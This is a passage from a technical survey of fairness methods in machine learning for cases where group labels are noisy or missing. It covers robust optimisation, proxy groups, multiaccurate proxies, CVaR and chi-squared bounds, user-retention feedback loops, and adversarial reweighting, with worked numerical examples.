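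Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude about real proxies. First, random relabelling is a mild kind of error. A surname proxy's errors depend on neighbourhood and income, and the naive method could do considerably worse with them than it did here. Second, randomly relabelling groups of different sizes changes the size of each labelled group, so the condition behind the DRO guarantee did not hold. DRO met the constraints anyway, probably because random errors are far from the worst case it protects against.

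### Rankings

Some lenders use a model to rank applicants and set the cut-off later. A common measure of a ranking is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen applicant who would repay scores higher than a randomly chosen applicant who would not. A fairness constraint can require this probability to be similar across groups.

An AUC compares people who would repay with people who would not, so errors in the group label can enter through either person in a comparison. Suppose the total variation distance between the true and labelled group is 0.1 among people who would repay and 0.1 among those who would not. One can then pair draws from the true group with draws from the labelled group so that each pair matches 90% of the time. Both people in a comparison match with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the group's true AUC can differ from the measured one by up to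 19 percentage points, on a scale where random guessing scores 50% and a perfect ranking scores 100%.

*Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends DRO to this setting. The lender needs more information than before, because error rates may differ between people who repay and people who default.

### Proxies built for later training

The robust methods use a poor group label and limit the harm from its errors. Another strategy is to choose or build a proxy so that fairness for the proxy carries over to the true groups.

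Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2018), in *Proxy Fairness*, tried the simplest version, which replaces the unknown groups with "proxy groups", related categories already in the data. They added a constant for each proxy group to a trained classifier's scores, choosing the constants to meet a fairness goal for those groups. In most tests the goal was accurate coverage, meaning that each group's share of positive predictions matches its share of positive outcomes.

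One classifier decided which local businesses to recommend. The true groups were small, medium and large businesses, and the proxy groups were three equal bands based on the number of photos users had uploaded. On about a million test examples, training with the proxy groups cut the average coverage error across the true groups from 9.3 to 6.6 points, with almost no loss of accuracy. Training with the true groups would have cut it to 0.3. In another test, with about 500 providers of search results, grouping the providers into 100 bands by size cut the error only from 16.1 to 13.9 points, while treating each provider as its own group cut it to 6.3.

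On Adult, correcting coverage by sex reduced the average error across racial groups from 3.7 to 2.2 points, almost as much as correcting by race did. Correcting by race also roughly halved the error between the sexes. Sex is a poor guide to race, so these gains more likely came from correcting a classifier that predicted too few high earners overall than from identifying people's group. Correcting coverage for any set of groups that includes everyone also corrects the total, which helps every other group on average. Equal opportunity compares each group with the overall rate, so it does not provide this benefit. Gupta and colleagues found that the same proxies barely helped when they switched to that goal.

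They also prove a limited guarantee, which treats each model as a point in space. One region contains the models that are fair to the true groups, and another contains the models that are fair to the proxy groups. If both regions are convex and overlap, and the training loss rises equally in all directions from its minimum, adding the proxy constraints does not move the model further from the overlap. However, the constraints may not move the model closer, and if the regions do not overlap, the constraints can reduce both accuracy and fairness.

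Diana, Gill and colleagues (2022), in *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness*, ask exactly what a proxy must get right. They consider an organisation that holds true group labels and wants to supply a proxy to others, such as lenders, who will train their own models. Let z be 1 for members of a group and 0 for others, and let ẑ(x) be the proxy's estimate from the features. The proxy is good enough for a class of models H if, for every model h in the class,

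| E[z 1{h(X) ≠ Y}] / E[z] − E[ẑ 1{h(X) ≠ Y}] / E[ẑ] | ≤ α

The first fraction is the model's true error rate for the group, and the second is the rate a lender would calculate from the proxy. If this holds for every group and the lender equalises error rates according to the proxy, the true gap between groups is at most 2α. With α equal to one percentage point, groups that look equal under the proxy can differ by up to two points. For demographic parity, the event h(X) ≠ Y becomes h(X) = 1, meaning that the model approves the applicant.

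This property is a form of multiaccuracy, which requires correct totals over many overlapping sets of people but not correct guesses about individuals. In the opening counterexample, 20 of the 60 people with scores above 0.75 are members of group a. Assigning each person their most likely label gives a total of zero members. A proxy that assigns each person a probability of one third gives the correct total of 20 for any model that approves everyone in that band, although it can't identify which of them are members.

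The true membership probability, P(A = j | x), always satisfies the condition for demographic parity with α = 0. It satisfies the condition for error rates if group and outcome are independent given the features, for example when the features fully determine either one. This independence can easily fail in lending. Suppose 100 applicants have identical features, half belong to each group, and 40 members of group a and 30 members of group b would repay. A model that approves them all is wrong about 20% of a and 40% of b. The proxy gives everyone a probability of one half, so the estimated error rate is 30% for both groups.

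Learning the exact membership probability may take far too much data, so Diana and colleagues train a simpler proxy through a repeated game between two algorithms. An auditor searches H for the model whose errors show the largest gap between the true and estimated membership totals. A learner then adjusts the proxy to reduce that gap while staying close to the true labels. The final proxy averages the learner's choices over all rounds. When the lenders' tasks are unknown, the organisation can train on a whole class of possible outcomes or on a sample of similar tasks, which gives a guarantee for most tasks of that kind.

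The search step is a hard optimisation problem, so the auditor uses a heuristic and may miss a mismatch. The guarantee also covers only models in H. A proxy built for linear models may have the wrong totals in regions that only a neural network can pick out, and a lender that switched to such a network would get no warning.

### When the two datasets describe different people

Soft assignments and multiaccurate proxies both apply information from a dataset with group labels to one without. They assume that the relation between label and group is the same in both datasets, which may not hold if, for example, one covers voters and the other borrowers.

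*Distributionally Robust Data Join* (Awasthi, Jung and Morgenstern, 2022) drops the assumption that the two populations match. One dataset contains features and outcomes, such as a bank's loan file. The other contains the same features and some additional ones, which could include race, but no outcomes. The uncertainty set consists of every joint distribution of all these variables that lies within Wasserstein distance r₁ of the first dataset and r₂ of the second. The Wasserstein distance measures how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Training minimises the largest expected loss over the set.

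The analyst sets a smaller radius around a source they trust more. The two radii cannot both be small if the datasets differ, because no distribution would be close enough to both. If the radii are large, the set includes many implausible populations and the model becomes conservative, as with DRO around a noisy label. The method protects only the model's accuracy, so a lender that wanted equal approval rates would have to impose that constraint over the same set.

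### Training with a few true labels

Every guarantee so far depends on an estimate, such as an error rate or a membership probability, which can come from true labels for a few hundred applicants. Suppose a lender surveys 200 people whom its proxy assigned to group b and confirms that 180 of them belong to it. The label is right for 90%, with a 95% margin of error of about 4 points. To be safe, the lender should allow for 14% wrong labels instead of 10%, which tightens the robust constraint by the same amount. If the survey reached only 20 people with that label, the margin would be about 13 points, and a robust method may have to treat everyone alike.

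The lender could instead ignore the proxy and impose the fairness constraint on the surveyed people alone. With 200 people in each group, the measured gap would still have the ten-point margin of error described earlier. Training makes the problem worse because the algorithm searches for a model that looks fair on those particular people. If a lender tried 1,000 models that all had a true gap of 10 points, and their sampling errors were independent, about 25 would show no gap or a reversed one in the survey.

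Combining the two sources is usually better. To estimate the share of applicants who belong to b and get a loan, the lender can add up the proxy over its whole file and use the survey only to correct the proxy's mistakes:

(1/N) Σ ẑ_i Ŷ_i + (1/n) Σ (z_i − ẑ_i) Ŷ_i

The first sum covers all N applicants, and the second covers the n people with true labels. If those n people are a random sample, the estimate is right on average however bad the proxy is, and a good proxy makes it more precise. Suppose half the applicants belong to b, the bank approves half of each group, and the proxy is a yes-or-no label that is wrong at random for 10% of people. With a large loan file, 400 true labels give about the same precision as 1,500 would without the proxy.

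A training algorithm can recalculate the second sum for every model it considers and build the result into its constraint. This sum measures the mismatch in membership totals among the people the model approves, the same kind of mismatch that the auditor of Diana and colleagues searches for. A few hundred labels are enough to measure it for a handful of models, but not to search thousands of models for the largest mismatch, because some would show a large one by chance.

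## Bounding the worst group's loss when no group is labelled

The training methods so far all need some record of group membership, even if only a noisy guess or a few hundred survey answers. A speech-recognition service may have recordings and transcripts but no information about who its users are, and perhaps nobody knows in advance which accents it handles badly. The service can still limit the average error of every large group, because a group that makes up a fifth of its users cannot have a higher average error than the worst-served fifth.

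### From group size to a bound

Suppose every group makes up at least a share α of the population. Write p for the density of the whole population, p_k for the density of group k and α_k for the group's share. The population is a mixture of its groups, so p equals α_k p_k plus the contribution of everyone else, which cannot be negative. Therefore

p_k ≤ p / α_k ≤ p / α

If α is 0.2, no kind of person is more than five times as common in any group as in the population. The group's risk is then a weighted average of everyone's losses, in which the weights average 1 and none exceeds 1/α. This average is largest when the people with the highest losses, a share α of the population, all have weight 1/α and everyone else has weight zero. The result is the mean loss of the worst-off α share, which financial analysts call the conditional value at risk (CVaR):

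R_max(θ) ≤ CVaR_α(θ)

If 80 of 100 users have a loss of 0.1 and the other 20 have a loss of 0.9, the average loss is 0.26, which looks acceptable. At α = 0.2, the bound is the mean loss of the worst 20 users, which is 0.9. If those 20 are a group, the bound equals that group's risk. At α = 0.4, the bound falls to 0.5, the mean loss of the worst 40 users. This limits the risk of any group of 40 or more users, but not of a group of 20.

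Sorting people by loss is awkward during training, so most algorithms use an equivalent formula:

CVaR_α(θ) = min over η of { η + (1/α) E[(ℓ − η)₊] }

Here (ℓ − η)₊ is the amount by which a person's loss ℓ exceeds a threshold η, or zero if it does not. In the example, η = 0.5 gives 0.5 + 5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.9.

Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that the converse also holds. Any set of weights that averages 1 and never exceeds 1/α describes a possible group with a share of at least α. No smaller bound is therefore valid without more information about the groups.

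The bound covers every large enough group at once, including combinations such as older women with a regional accent. It limits only the loss, and does not make approval rates equal or identify the people with the highest losses.

### The chi-squared ball

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, proposed training against unknown groups with a different uncertainty set. Instead of capping each person's weight, they limit how far the weights stray from 1 on average. Let w be the weight that a distribution Q gives a person relative to the observed distribution P. The chi-squared divergence between the two is

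D(Q‖P) = E_P[(w − 1)²]

The uncertainty set, or ball, contains every distribution Q whose divergence from P is at most the radius r. The robust risk R_dro(θ; r) is the largest expected loss over that ball. It is an upper bound on the risk of every group whose distribution lies inside the ball, so r has to be large enough for the ball to contain every group's distribution.

Hashimoto and colleagues use the radius (1/α − 1)². A group's weights lie between 0 and 1/α, so when α is at most one half, no weight differs from 1 by more than 1/α − 1. (With two or more groups the smallest share cannot exceed one half.) The radius is valid, but it is larger than necessary. The weights average 1 and none exceeds 1/α, so

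E[(w − 1)²] = E[w²] − 1 ≤ (1/α) E[w] − 1 = 1/α − 1

A radius of 1/α − 1 is therefore enough. At α = 0.2 that is 4, compared with the published 16.

The robust risk also has an equivalent formula with a threshold, known as its dual:

R_dro(θ; r) = min over η of { C √(E[(ℓ − η)₊²]) + η }, where C = √(1 + r)

Hashimoto and colleagues print a different constant, √(1 + 2(1/α − 1)²), which does not match their definition of the divergence. They cite Duchi and Namkoong for the formula, but Duchi and Namkoong define the divergence with a factor of ½, so a radius ρ gives C = √(1 + 2ρ) in their version. *DORO* (2021) also uses the ½ and halves the radius accordingly. At α = 0.2, the published radius should give C = √17 (about 4.1), but the printed formula gives √33 (about 5.7). The smaller radius gives √5 (about 2.2).

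A constant that is too large still yields a valid upper bound, because it belongs to a larger ball. In the example with two loss values, all three constants give 0.9, since no average can exceed the highest loss. The differences appear once losses vary within the badly served group. Suppose that 16 of the 20 users have a loss of 0.7 and the other 4 have a loss of 1.7, so that the mean for the 20 remains 0.9:

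| Bound at α = 0.2 | Radius r | C | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | – | – | 0.90 |
| Chi-squared, smallest sufficient radius | 4 | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| Chi-squared, published radius | 16 | 4.12 | 1.52 |
| Chi-squared, printed constant | 32 | 5.74 | 1.70 |

The last value is the loss of the worst 4 users, who are far fewer than the 20 that α was meant to describe.

CVaR is never looser than the chi-squared bound. *Alpha and Prejudice* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) proves this for the published radius. It also holds for the smaller radius, because the smaller ball still contains every distribution that CVaR considers. Hashimoto and colleagues chose the chi-squared ball because it was easy to optimise and did better than other divergences in their tests. Li and colleagues point to a weakness of CVaR that may help to explain this: when α is small, very few training examples affect the model at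 each step.

The two approaches are closely related. Duchi and Namkoong show that a robust risk of this type is a worst-case mixture of CVaRs at different values of α, so it does not correspond to a single group size. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) extends the connection to coherent risk measures, a broad class used in finance. Each such measure equals the loss of a worst-case subpopulation when the subpopulation sizes are chosen appropriately.

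### Training with a loss threshold

The dual turns a contest between a model and an adversary into something close to ordinary training. For a fixed threshold η, the trainer minimises the average of (ℓ − η)₊². The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a threshold η.
2. Compute each person's loss under the current model. Ignore anyone below η, and square the excess for everyone else.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the average squared excess, and repeat from step 2 until it stops improving.
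4. Calculate the bound for the finished model, then try another η and keep the pair with the lowest bound.

If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, a binary search finds the best threshold η. For other models, Hashimoto and colleagues treat η as a setting to tune.

Squaring the excess makes large losses count for more. With η = 0.5, a loss of 0.9 exceeds the threshold by 0.4 and a loss of 0.6 exceeds it by 0.1, so the person with the larger loss has four times as much influence on the next adjustment. Under CVaR, both people would have the same influence.

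The constant C affects only the choice of η and does not appear in steps 2 and 3. A larger C raises η. For the losses in the table, the smallest sufficient radius gives a best threshold of 0.08, so all 100 users affect the model. The published radius gives a best threshold of 0.64, and the 80 well-served users no longer affect the next adjustment.

### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto and colleagues studied services that retrain on data from their own users. If a speech recogniser often misunderstands people with a certain accent, some of them will stop using it. The next model has fewer recordings of that accent to learn from and will probably handle it even worse.

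Their retention model puts this in one equation. Let λ_k(t) be the expected number of users from group k in round t, b_k the number of new users who join each round, and ν(R) the fraction who stay when their group's risk is R. Then

λ_k(t + 1) = λ_k(t) ν(R_k(θ_t)) + b_k

The function ν falls as risk rises. After each round the service trains a new model θ on whoever remains.

The loop can start even when two groups have the same size and the same loss. Suppose every user in one group has the value −1 and every user in the other has the value 1. The model is a single number θ, and each user's loss is the squared distance from θ. Ordinary training sets θ to the average value, which is 0 for groups of equal size, so both groups have a loss of 1. If the fraction of users who stay at loss R is ν(R) = e^(−R), about 37% of each group stays.

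Now suppose chance leaves 1,010 users at 1 and 990 at −1, with 632 new users joining each group every round. The average moves to 0.01. The larger group's loss falls to 0.98 and the smaller group's rises to 1.02, so the larger group keeps a slightly higher share of its users. In the next round the groups have about 1,011 and 989 users, and the gap between their sizes has grown from 20 to 22. While the gap is small, it grows by a factor of 3/e, or about 1.10, each round.

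Hashimoto and colleagues derive a general test for instability of this kind. It compares how strongly a shift in the group mix changes the groups' losses with how strongly the losses change retention. In this example the first quantity is 4 and the second is 2(e − 1), or about 3.4, so the equal position is unstable. (Their text gives the second derivative of the loss as ½. It is 2, and ½ is its inverse, which is what the test requires.)

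The estimate eventually approaches the value of one group. That group then loses almost nobody and keeps growing, while the other retains only about 2% of its users each round and consists almost entirely of newcomers. If the loss is the absolute distance, the best estimate is the median, and the collapse is immediate because one extra user at −1 moves the median to −1, whatever the retention function.

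Training against the worst-off share of users stops the feedback loop in this example. With α = 0.2, the worst-off fifth of users always lies in whichever group is further from θ, so the best θ is still 0 even when the groups have 1,010 and 990 members. Both groups then keep the same fraction of their users, and the difference in their sizes shrinks from 20 to about 7 in one round.

Hashimoto and colleagues also prove, more generally, that no group's share falls below α if the robust risk stays low enough in every round. Suppose α is 0.2, a group supplies 30% of new users, and no group ever keeps more than 90% of its members. The group's share then does not fall below 20% as long as it keeps at least 85% of its members each round. The service cannot easily check whether the group meets this retention rate, because it does not know which users belong to the group. The model may also be unable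 to achieve low enough risk for every group.

### The simulation and the autocomplete study

In the main simulation, a model sorts points into two classes for two groups of 1,000 users each. One straight boundary works well for both groups, but the best boundary for either group alone is no better than chance for the other. Users leave at a rate equal to their group's error, and 1,000 new users join each group every round. Ordinary logistic regression worked well for both groups at first, but on most runs one group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. The robust version, with η set for α = 0.2, kept the minority's accuracy at about 80%, and at 75% even when the minority was only 1% of users.

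The second study used human participants. Hashimoto and colleagues trained ten simple autocomplete systems, which suggest the next word from the previous one, on 366,361 tweets. Earlier researchers had sorted the tweets into African-American English and Standard-American English by estimating the writers' demographic group. Hashimoto and colleagues trained an ordinary and a robust system on each of five mixes, which contained 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90% African-American English.

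Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, each retyped ten tweets on an on-screen keyboard with help from one of the systems. They then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the suggestions in their own writing. Fifty workers tested each combination of system and dialect, giving 1,000 responses in total. The researchers fitted curves to these answers and used the curves in the retention model to simulate many rounds.

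In the simulated rounds, robust training raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.70 to 0.85, while the majority's figures fell slightly. Because retention compounds over rounds, this gain can double a group's eventual size. With 100 new users each round, a group levels off at about 333 members if it keeps 70% of them and about 667 if it keeps 85%.

These results are weaker evidence about real minority users than they first appear. The researchers assigned workers to a dialect by the tweets they retyped and did not recruit them by group, so a worker who retyped African-American English may never have written it otherwise. They measured retention with a yes-or-no question about future use, so nobody had to leave a service to count as lost. To measure satisfaction, they asked how happy workers were with the task as a whole.

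Accuracy alone also cannot explain why, under robust training, workers typing the minority dialect were happier than those typing the majority dialect. Based on the written comments, the researchers suspected that people valued correct slang suggestions more than correct suggestions of common words. The training loss did not reflect that preference.

### What protection costs the majority

The simulation was favourable to robust training because one boundary suited both groups. Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022), in *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, tested a harder case. A straight boundary could classify either group perfectly, but no single one could do so for both. The majority made up 80% of the data, and users altered their features in response to the model. After 30 rounds with the weakest response, the accuracies were:

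| Training | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ERM) | 89.3% | 54.0% | 83.4% |
| Robust (DRO) | 68.7% | 67.0% | 68.4% |

The minority gained 13 points of accuracy and the majority lost almost 21. Peet-Pare and colleagues describe this as a successful balance. Someone who cares about total accuracy would object that robust training led to wrong predictions for 15 more people in every 100. Hashimoto and colleagues accept that this dispute carries over to their method from the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, under which a society is judged by how well its worst-off group fares. Critics of Rawls find that principle far too averse to risk.

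The trade-off is much smaller when the model is flexible enough to fit every group well. Duchi and Namkoong replaced some of 60,000 handwritten digits with typed ones and trained a classifier on features from a neural network. Their largest radius, ρ = 50, equals 100 when the divergence is defined without the factor of ½, which is enough to protect groups that make up about 1% of the data. When typed digits made up 10% of the training data, robust training cut the error on them from 2.1% to 0.6%. When they made up 1%, it cut the error from 6.0% to 5.2%. The error on handwritten digits rose by at most 0.2 percentage points and stayed below 1%.

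Robust training could not make up for entirely missing data. When the training set contained no typed digits, robust training raised the error on typed sixes from 35.6% to 38.4%, although it slightly lowered the error on typed digits overall.

### Retraining and retention since 2018

Researchers now study such loops as performative prediction, which covers any model that changes its own future data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) lists the model of Hashimoto and colleagues among the early special cases of performative prediction. Much of this research is about when repeated retraining converges. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), convergence is guaranteed if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model, but not if any of these conditions fails.

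Peet-Pare and colleagues proved a matching result for repeated robust training with divergence balls. In their test on credit data, both ordinary and robust retraining converged when borrowers responded weakly to the model, and neither converged when borrowers responded very strongly. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) proves convergence for balls based on Wasserstein distance.

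Convergence alone does not guarantee that a model serves a minority well. It means only that further retraining would leave the model unchanged, which can be true of a model that serves one group and has driven away the other. Peet-Pare and colleagues infer that robust retraining should converge to fair models, but their theorem does not prove this.

The retention model also assumes that people leave because of the loss that training minimises. In *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) examined nearly the same dynamics for two known groups and found that imposing a fairness criterion in each round can still let one group shrink if it does not equalise whatever makes people leave. For example, a rejected loan applicant may go elsewhere even if the rejection was correct, and neither equal error rates nor a low worst-group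 loss would keep such applicants. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) cites several results in which round-by-round fairness failed over the full period or harmed the disadvantaged group.

*Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) models groups that choose between several competing providers, each of which retrains on its own users. The groups often end up with different providers. A group that leaves one speech recogniser may then get better service from another, whereas in the single-provider model it disappears from the user base.

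### Choosing how small a group to protect

The guarantee requires α to be no larger than the smallest group's share of users. If α is too large, the bound still gives some protection, because a group's total loss cannot exceed the total loss of the α share of users with the highest losses. With α = 0.2, for example, the average loss of a group that makes up 5% of users can be up to four times the bound. If α is too small, training may concentrate on a few people who have only high losses in common, and some of those losses may come from recording errors.

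Public statistics can suggest a value when the groups of interest are known. A census gives a group's share of the population, but its share of a service's users may be much lower, particularly if the service has treated it badly. Li and colleagues suggest estimating the share from the users themselves by randomised response, a survey technique that protects each person's answer. Each user flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the user flips again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. The share of "yes" answers is then

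β = ¼ + α/2, so α = 2β − ½

If 35% of users answer "yes", the group's share is about 20%. No individual answer is conclusive, since a quarter of non-members also say "yes". This noise makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 respondents, the 95% margin of error is about six points, so a cautious service would set α at 0.14.

This approach works only if someone has already identified the group. Otherwise, choosing α is a policy decision about how small a minority the service is willing to protect. A threshold of 10% covers women and most large ethnic groups but may miss elderly members of one ethnic group.

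Many researchers choose α by trial and error. *Just Train Twice* (2021) tunes it, although the CVaR bound holds only if α is no larger than the smallest group's share. Average accuracy is a poor measure for tuning α because it favours ordinary training.

Duchi and Namkoong propose two substitutes. The first sorts the data into five equal parts by outcome, holds back a fifth of each, and picks the setting with the lowest loss on the worst held-back part. The second tunes the setting on a small extra dataset from a group known to fare worse than average. In a simulation with 1,000 training examples, tuning on 100 examples from a moderately disadvantaged group also helped a more extreme group that was absent from the training data. Both methods assume that the difficult cases available for tuning resemble the unknown ones, and neither adds to the formal guarantee.

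Even with a well-chosen α, the bound can be far higher than the loss of any real group. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) points out that divergence balls include many changes to the data that are unrelated to demographics.

### Computation and sample size

Most large models learn from small random batches of examples. This causes no systematic error in ordinary training, because the average loss in a batch matches the population's on average. But the loss of the worst-off share tends to be lower in a small batch than in the population. In the example with 80 losses of 0.1 and 20 of 0.9, the true CVaR at α = 0.2 is 0.9. In a random batch of five, the worst fifth is a single user, and about a third of batches contain nobody with a loss of 0.9. The average estimate is therefore 0.64, rising to 0.81 with batches of 50.

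*Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) proves that this error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√(αn), where n is the batch size. It also shows that, when the loss is convex, getting within ε of the best possible CVaR takes on the order of 1/(αε²) gradient evaluations, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary training. No algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. Protecting groups of 1% can therefore take about 100 times as many gradient evaluations as ordinary training. The guarantee for the chi-squared ball is weaker, at r/ε³. Hashimoto and colleagues gave no such figures for their own algorithm.

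In experiments on digits and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Levy and colleagues found that the batch error was smaller than the theory suggested, and negligible even with batches of about ten. Their methods needed between 9 and 36 times fewer gradient evaluations than methods that compute every loss at each step. The experiments used linear models, and the guarantees do not cover training deep neural networks, whose loss is not convex.

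An estimate of CVaR at α = 0.01 from 10,000 users relies mostly on the 100 with the highest losses, and more computation cannot make up for having so few. If losses cannot exceed a fixed limit, halving α roughly doubles the number of users needed for the same precision.

Losses without a limit are much harder to handle. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, study data in which extreme losses are rare but very large. Their bound on the excess risk of the trained model is proportional to

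(1/α) n^(−λ/(1 + λ))

The number λ, between 0 and 1, is smaller when extreme losses are more common. Even at λ = 1, where the variance is finite, halving α requires four times as many people to keep the same bound, and at λ = ½ eight times as many. Mulumudi and colleagues also prove that a single extreme observation can change which of two models has the lower estimated CVaR, even when one is clearly better in the population. This is unlikely in a large sample, but its probability falls slowly as the sample grows.

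## Which people worst-case training favours, and methods that narrow the choice

The people with the highest losses need not belong to a protected group. Suppose a service has 20 minority users, 10 of whom have a loss of 1, and 80 majority users, 20 of whom have a loss of 1. Everyone else has a loss of 0. The minority's risk is 0.5 and the majority's is 0.25, so the worst-group risk is 0.5. At α = 0.2, the CVaR bound is 1.0, because the 20 worst-off users all have a loss of 1.

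Training against that bound concentrates on the 30 users with a loss of 1, two thirds of whom belong to the majority. The minority is still over-represented, since it makes up a third of the high-loss users but only a fifth of all users. In general, a group's share of the high-loss users is its share of the population multiplied by its high-loss rate and divided by the overall high-loss rate. For the minority here, that is 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.3, or one third.

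Over-representation does not guarantee that training will help the minority. Suppose the model can improve in only one of two ways:

| Change to the model | Bound at α = 0.2 | Minority risk | Majority risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Removes all 20 high losses in the majority | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Removes all 10 high losses in the minority | 1.0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Robust training, like ordinary training, picks the first change, which leaves the minority's risk the same. The second change halves the worst-group risk but does not affect the bound, because 20 users still have a loss of 1.

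### Why the bound can be loose

The bound is loose in this example because losses vary within each group. Hashimoto and colleagues expect it to be tight when all members of a group have the same loss, since the worst-off share can then coincide with a group. Their method does worst when α is small and a group with a low average loss contains a badly served fraction as large as α. Training then improves results for a group that was already doing well.

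Wrong labels also loosen the bound. If 2% of the training labels are wrong and a good model disagrees with all of them, those examples can make up a fifth of the worst-off tenth and all of the worst-off fiftieth. A smaller α, meant to protect smaller groups, therefore gives wrong labels more influence.

A third problem arises when the loss records only whether a prediction is right or wrong. Every loss is then zero or one, so the bound depends only on the number of errors. CVaR equals the overall error rate divided by α, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose 20 of 100 users are in the minority. One model makes 10 errors on the minority and 5 on the majority, and another makes 4 and 12. At α = 0.2 their bounds are 0.75 and 0.80, so robust training selects the first model, as ordinary training does, even though it gets half of the minority wrong and the second gets only a fifth wrong. Hashimoto and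 colleagues credit a 2018 paper by Hu and colleagues with the point that the bound can be loose for such losses.

Most classifiers train on a smoother substitute such as the log loss, which depends on the probability the model gave the true outcome. Robust and ordinary training then differ, but examples with very high losses gain influence. A probability of 40% gives a log loss of 0.92, and a probability of 1% gives 4.6. Both predictions are wrong, but with a chi-squared ball and a loss threshold of 0.5, the second counts about ten times as much as the first. If the second example's label is a recording error, robust training gives the most weight to fitting an incorrect label.

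Hashimoto and colleagues call their method unsuitable for high-stakes uses such as loans, criminality or admissions, because the minorities it implicitly protects may differ from the demographic groups known to suffer from historical and social bias. At a bank, for example, the applicants whose repayment is hardest to predict might be self-employed people of every race. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that smoothness assumptions could reduce this mismatch, and later methods restrict the weights in several other ways.

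### Weights that depend on features

Adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), which Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, introduced, replaces the free choice of weights with a second model. This adversary sees each person's features x and outcome y, but not the person's loss or group. It produces a score f between 0 and 1, which the algorithm converts into a weight:

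λ_i = 1 + n f(x_i, y_i) / Σ f(x_j, y_j)

The sum runs over all n people. The two models train in turn: the adversary adjusts f to raise the weighted loss, and the main model adjusts its predictions to lower it. Everyone keeps a weight of at least 1. If f is close to 1 for a third of people and close to 0 for the rest, that third get weights of about 4 and the rest get weights of about 1.

The adversary in the experiments was linear, so it could raise the weight of a whole region but could not single out scattered individuals. Suppose the 20 minority users in the opening example all live in one district. Their average loss is twice the majority's, so the adversary can gain by raising the weight of everyone there, including the 10 users with no loss. Randomly mislabelled people have no shared feature like the district, so the adversary cannot single them out. But if the 20 high-loss majority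 users are all under 25, the adversary can find them even more easily, because their average loss is higher than the district's.

Lahoti and colleagues measured ranking accuracy (AUC) for groups defined by race and sex. They compared ARL with chi-squared DRO and with weights inversely proportional to the size of each person's true group. The table gives AUC in per cent, averaged over ten runs, on the Adult income data and on a dataset about law school admission:

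| Training | Adult, everyone | Adult, worst group | Law school, everyone | Law school, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.8 | 86.7 | 81.3 | 79.0 |
| DRO, threshold tuned as Hashimoto and colleagues proposed | 87.4 | 84.3 | 66.2 | 63.8 |
| DRO, threshold tuned for overall AUC | 89.9 | 86.9 | 70.9 | 68.3 |
| Weights from true groups | 89.7 | 87.6 | 79.4 | 77.2 |
| ARL | 90.7 | 88.1 | 82.3 | 79.8 |

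ARL raises the worst group's AUC by about one point over ordinary training, though the smallest group in Adult gained more, from 87.5 to 94.2. Part of the improvement may come from rebalancing the two outcomes, which has little to do with demographic groups. Because the adversary receives the outcome as an input, it gave high weights to all the high earners in Adult, who are 23% of the data, including those the model already predicted correctly.

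The method cannot help a group that features and outcomes do not reveal. To test whether they reveal group membership, Lahoti and colleagues trained a linear model to predict it from both. The model predicted race correctly for 90% of people in the Adult dataset, but guessing "white" for everyone would have been correct for about 85%.

ARL's protection against wrong labels also has limits. When outcomes in the Adult dataset were flipped at random, ARL and DRO performed almost equally well for women as long as fewer than 20% of the labels were wrong. Beyond that point, DRO, which was set to protect groups making up 20% of the data, got much worse, while ARL declined less. A more flexible adversary could pick out smaller regions of the data, but might also pick out individual errors.

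### Discarding the highest losses

*DORO* (distributional and outlier robust optimisation) deals with outliers more directly, by ignoring the fraction ε of examples with the highest losses. For each batch, the algorithm computes the losses, drops the highest, finds the best threshold η for the rest, and updates the model. In a batch of 1,000 with ε = 0.01 and α = 0.2, the CVaR version drops the 10 highest losses and trains on roughly the next 200.

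The case for this method rests on an experiment with COMPAS, where the task is to predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. Both CVaR and chi-squared DRO were less accurate than ordinary training, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. The researchers then removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples in five rounds, each time dropping the 200 that an ordinary model fitted worst. On the remaining data, DRO became accurate and stable. Flipping a fifth of the remaining labels barely affected the results of ordinary training but made DRO's much worse.

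This shows that DRO is sensitive to examples with very high losses, but not that the original 1,000 were errors. Some may have been defendants with correct records whose behaviour was hard to predict. The method also discards high-loss examples whether or not they are errors. If a group makes up 1% of users and the model serves it worst, setting ε to 0.01 discards that group.

The accompanying guarantee is weak. If σ² is an upper limit on the average squared loss in the clean data, then

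R_max ≤ max{ 3 × DORO risk, (3σ/α) √(ε/(1 − ε)) }

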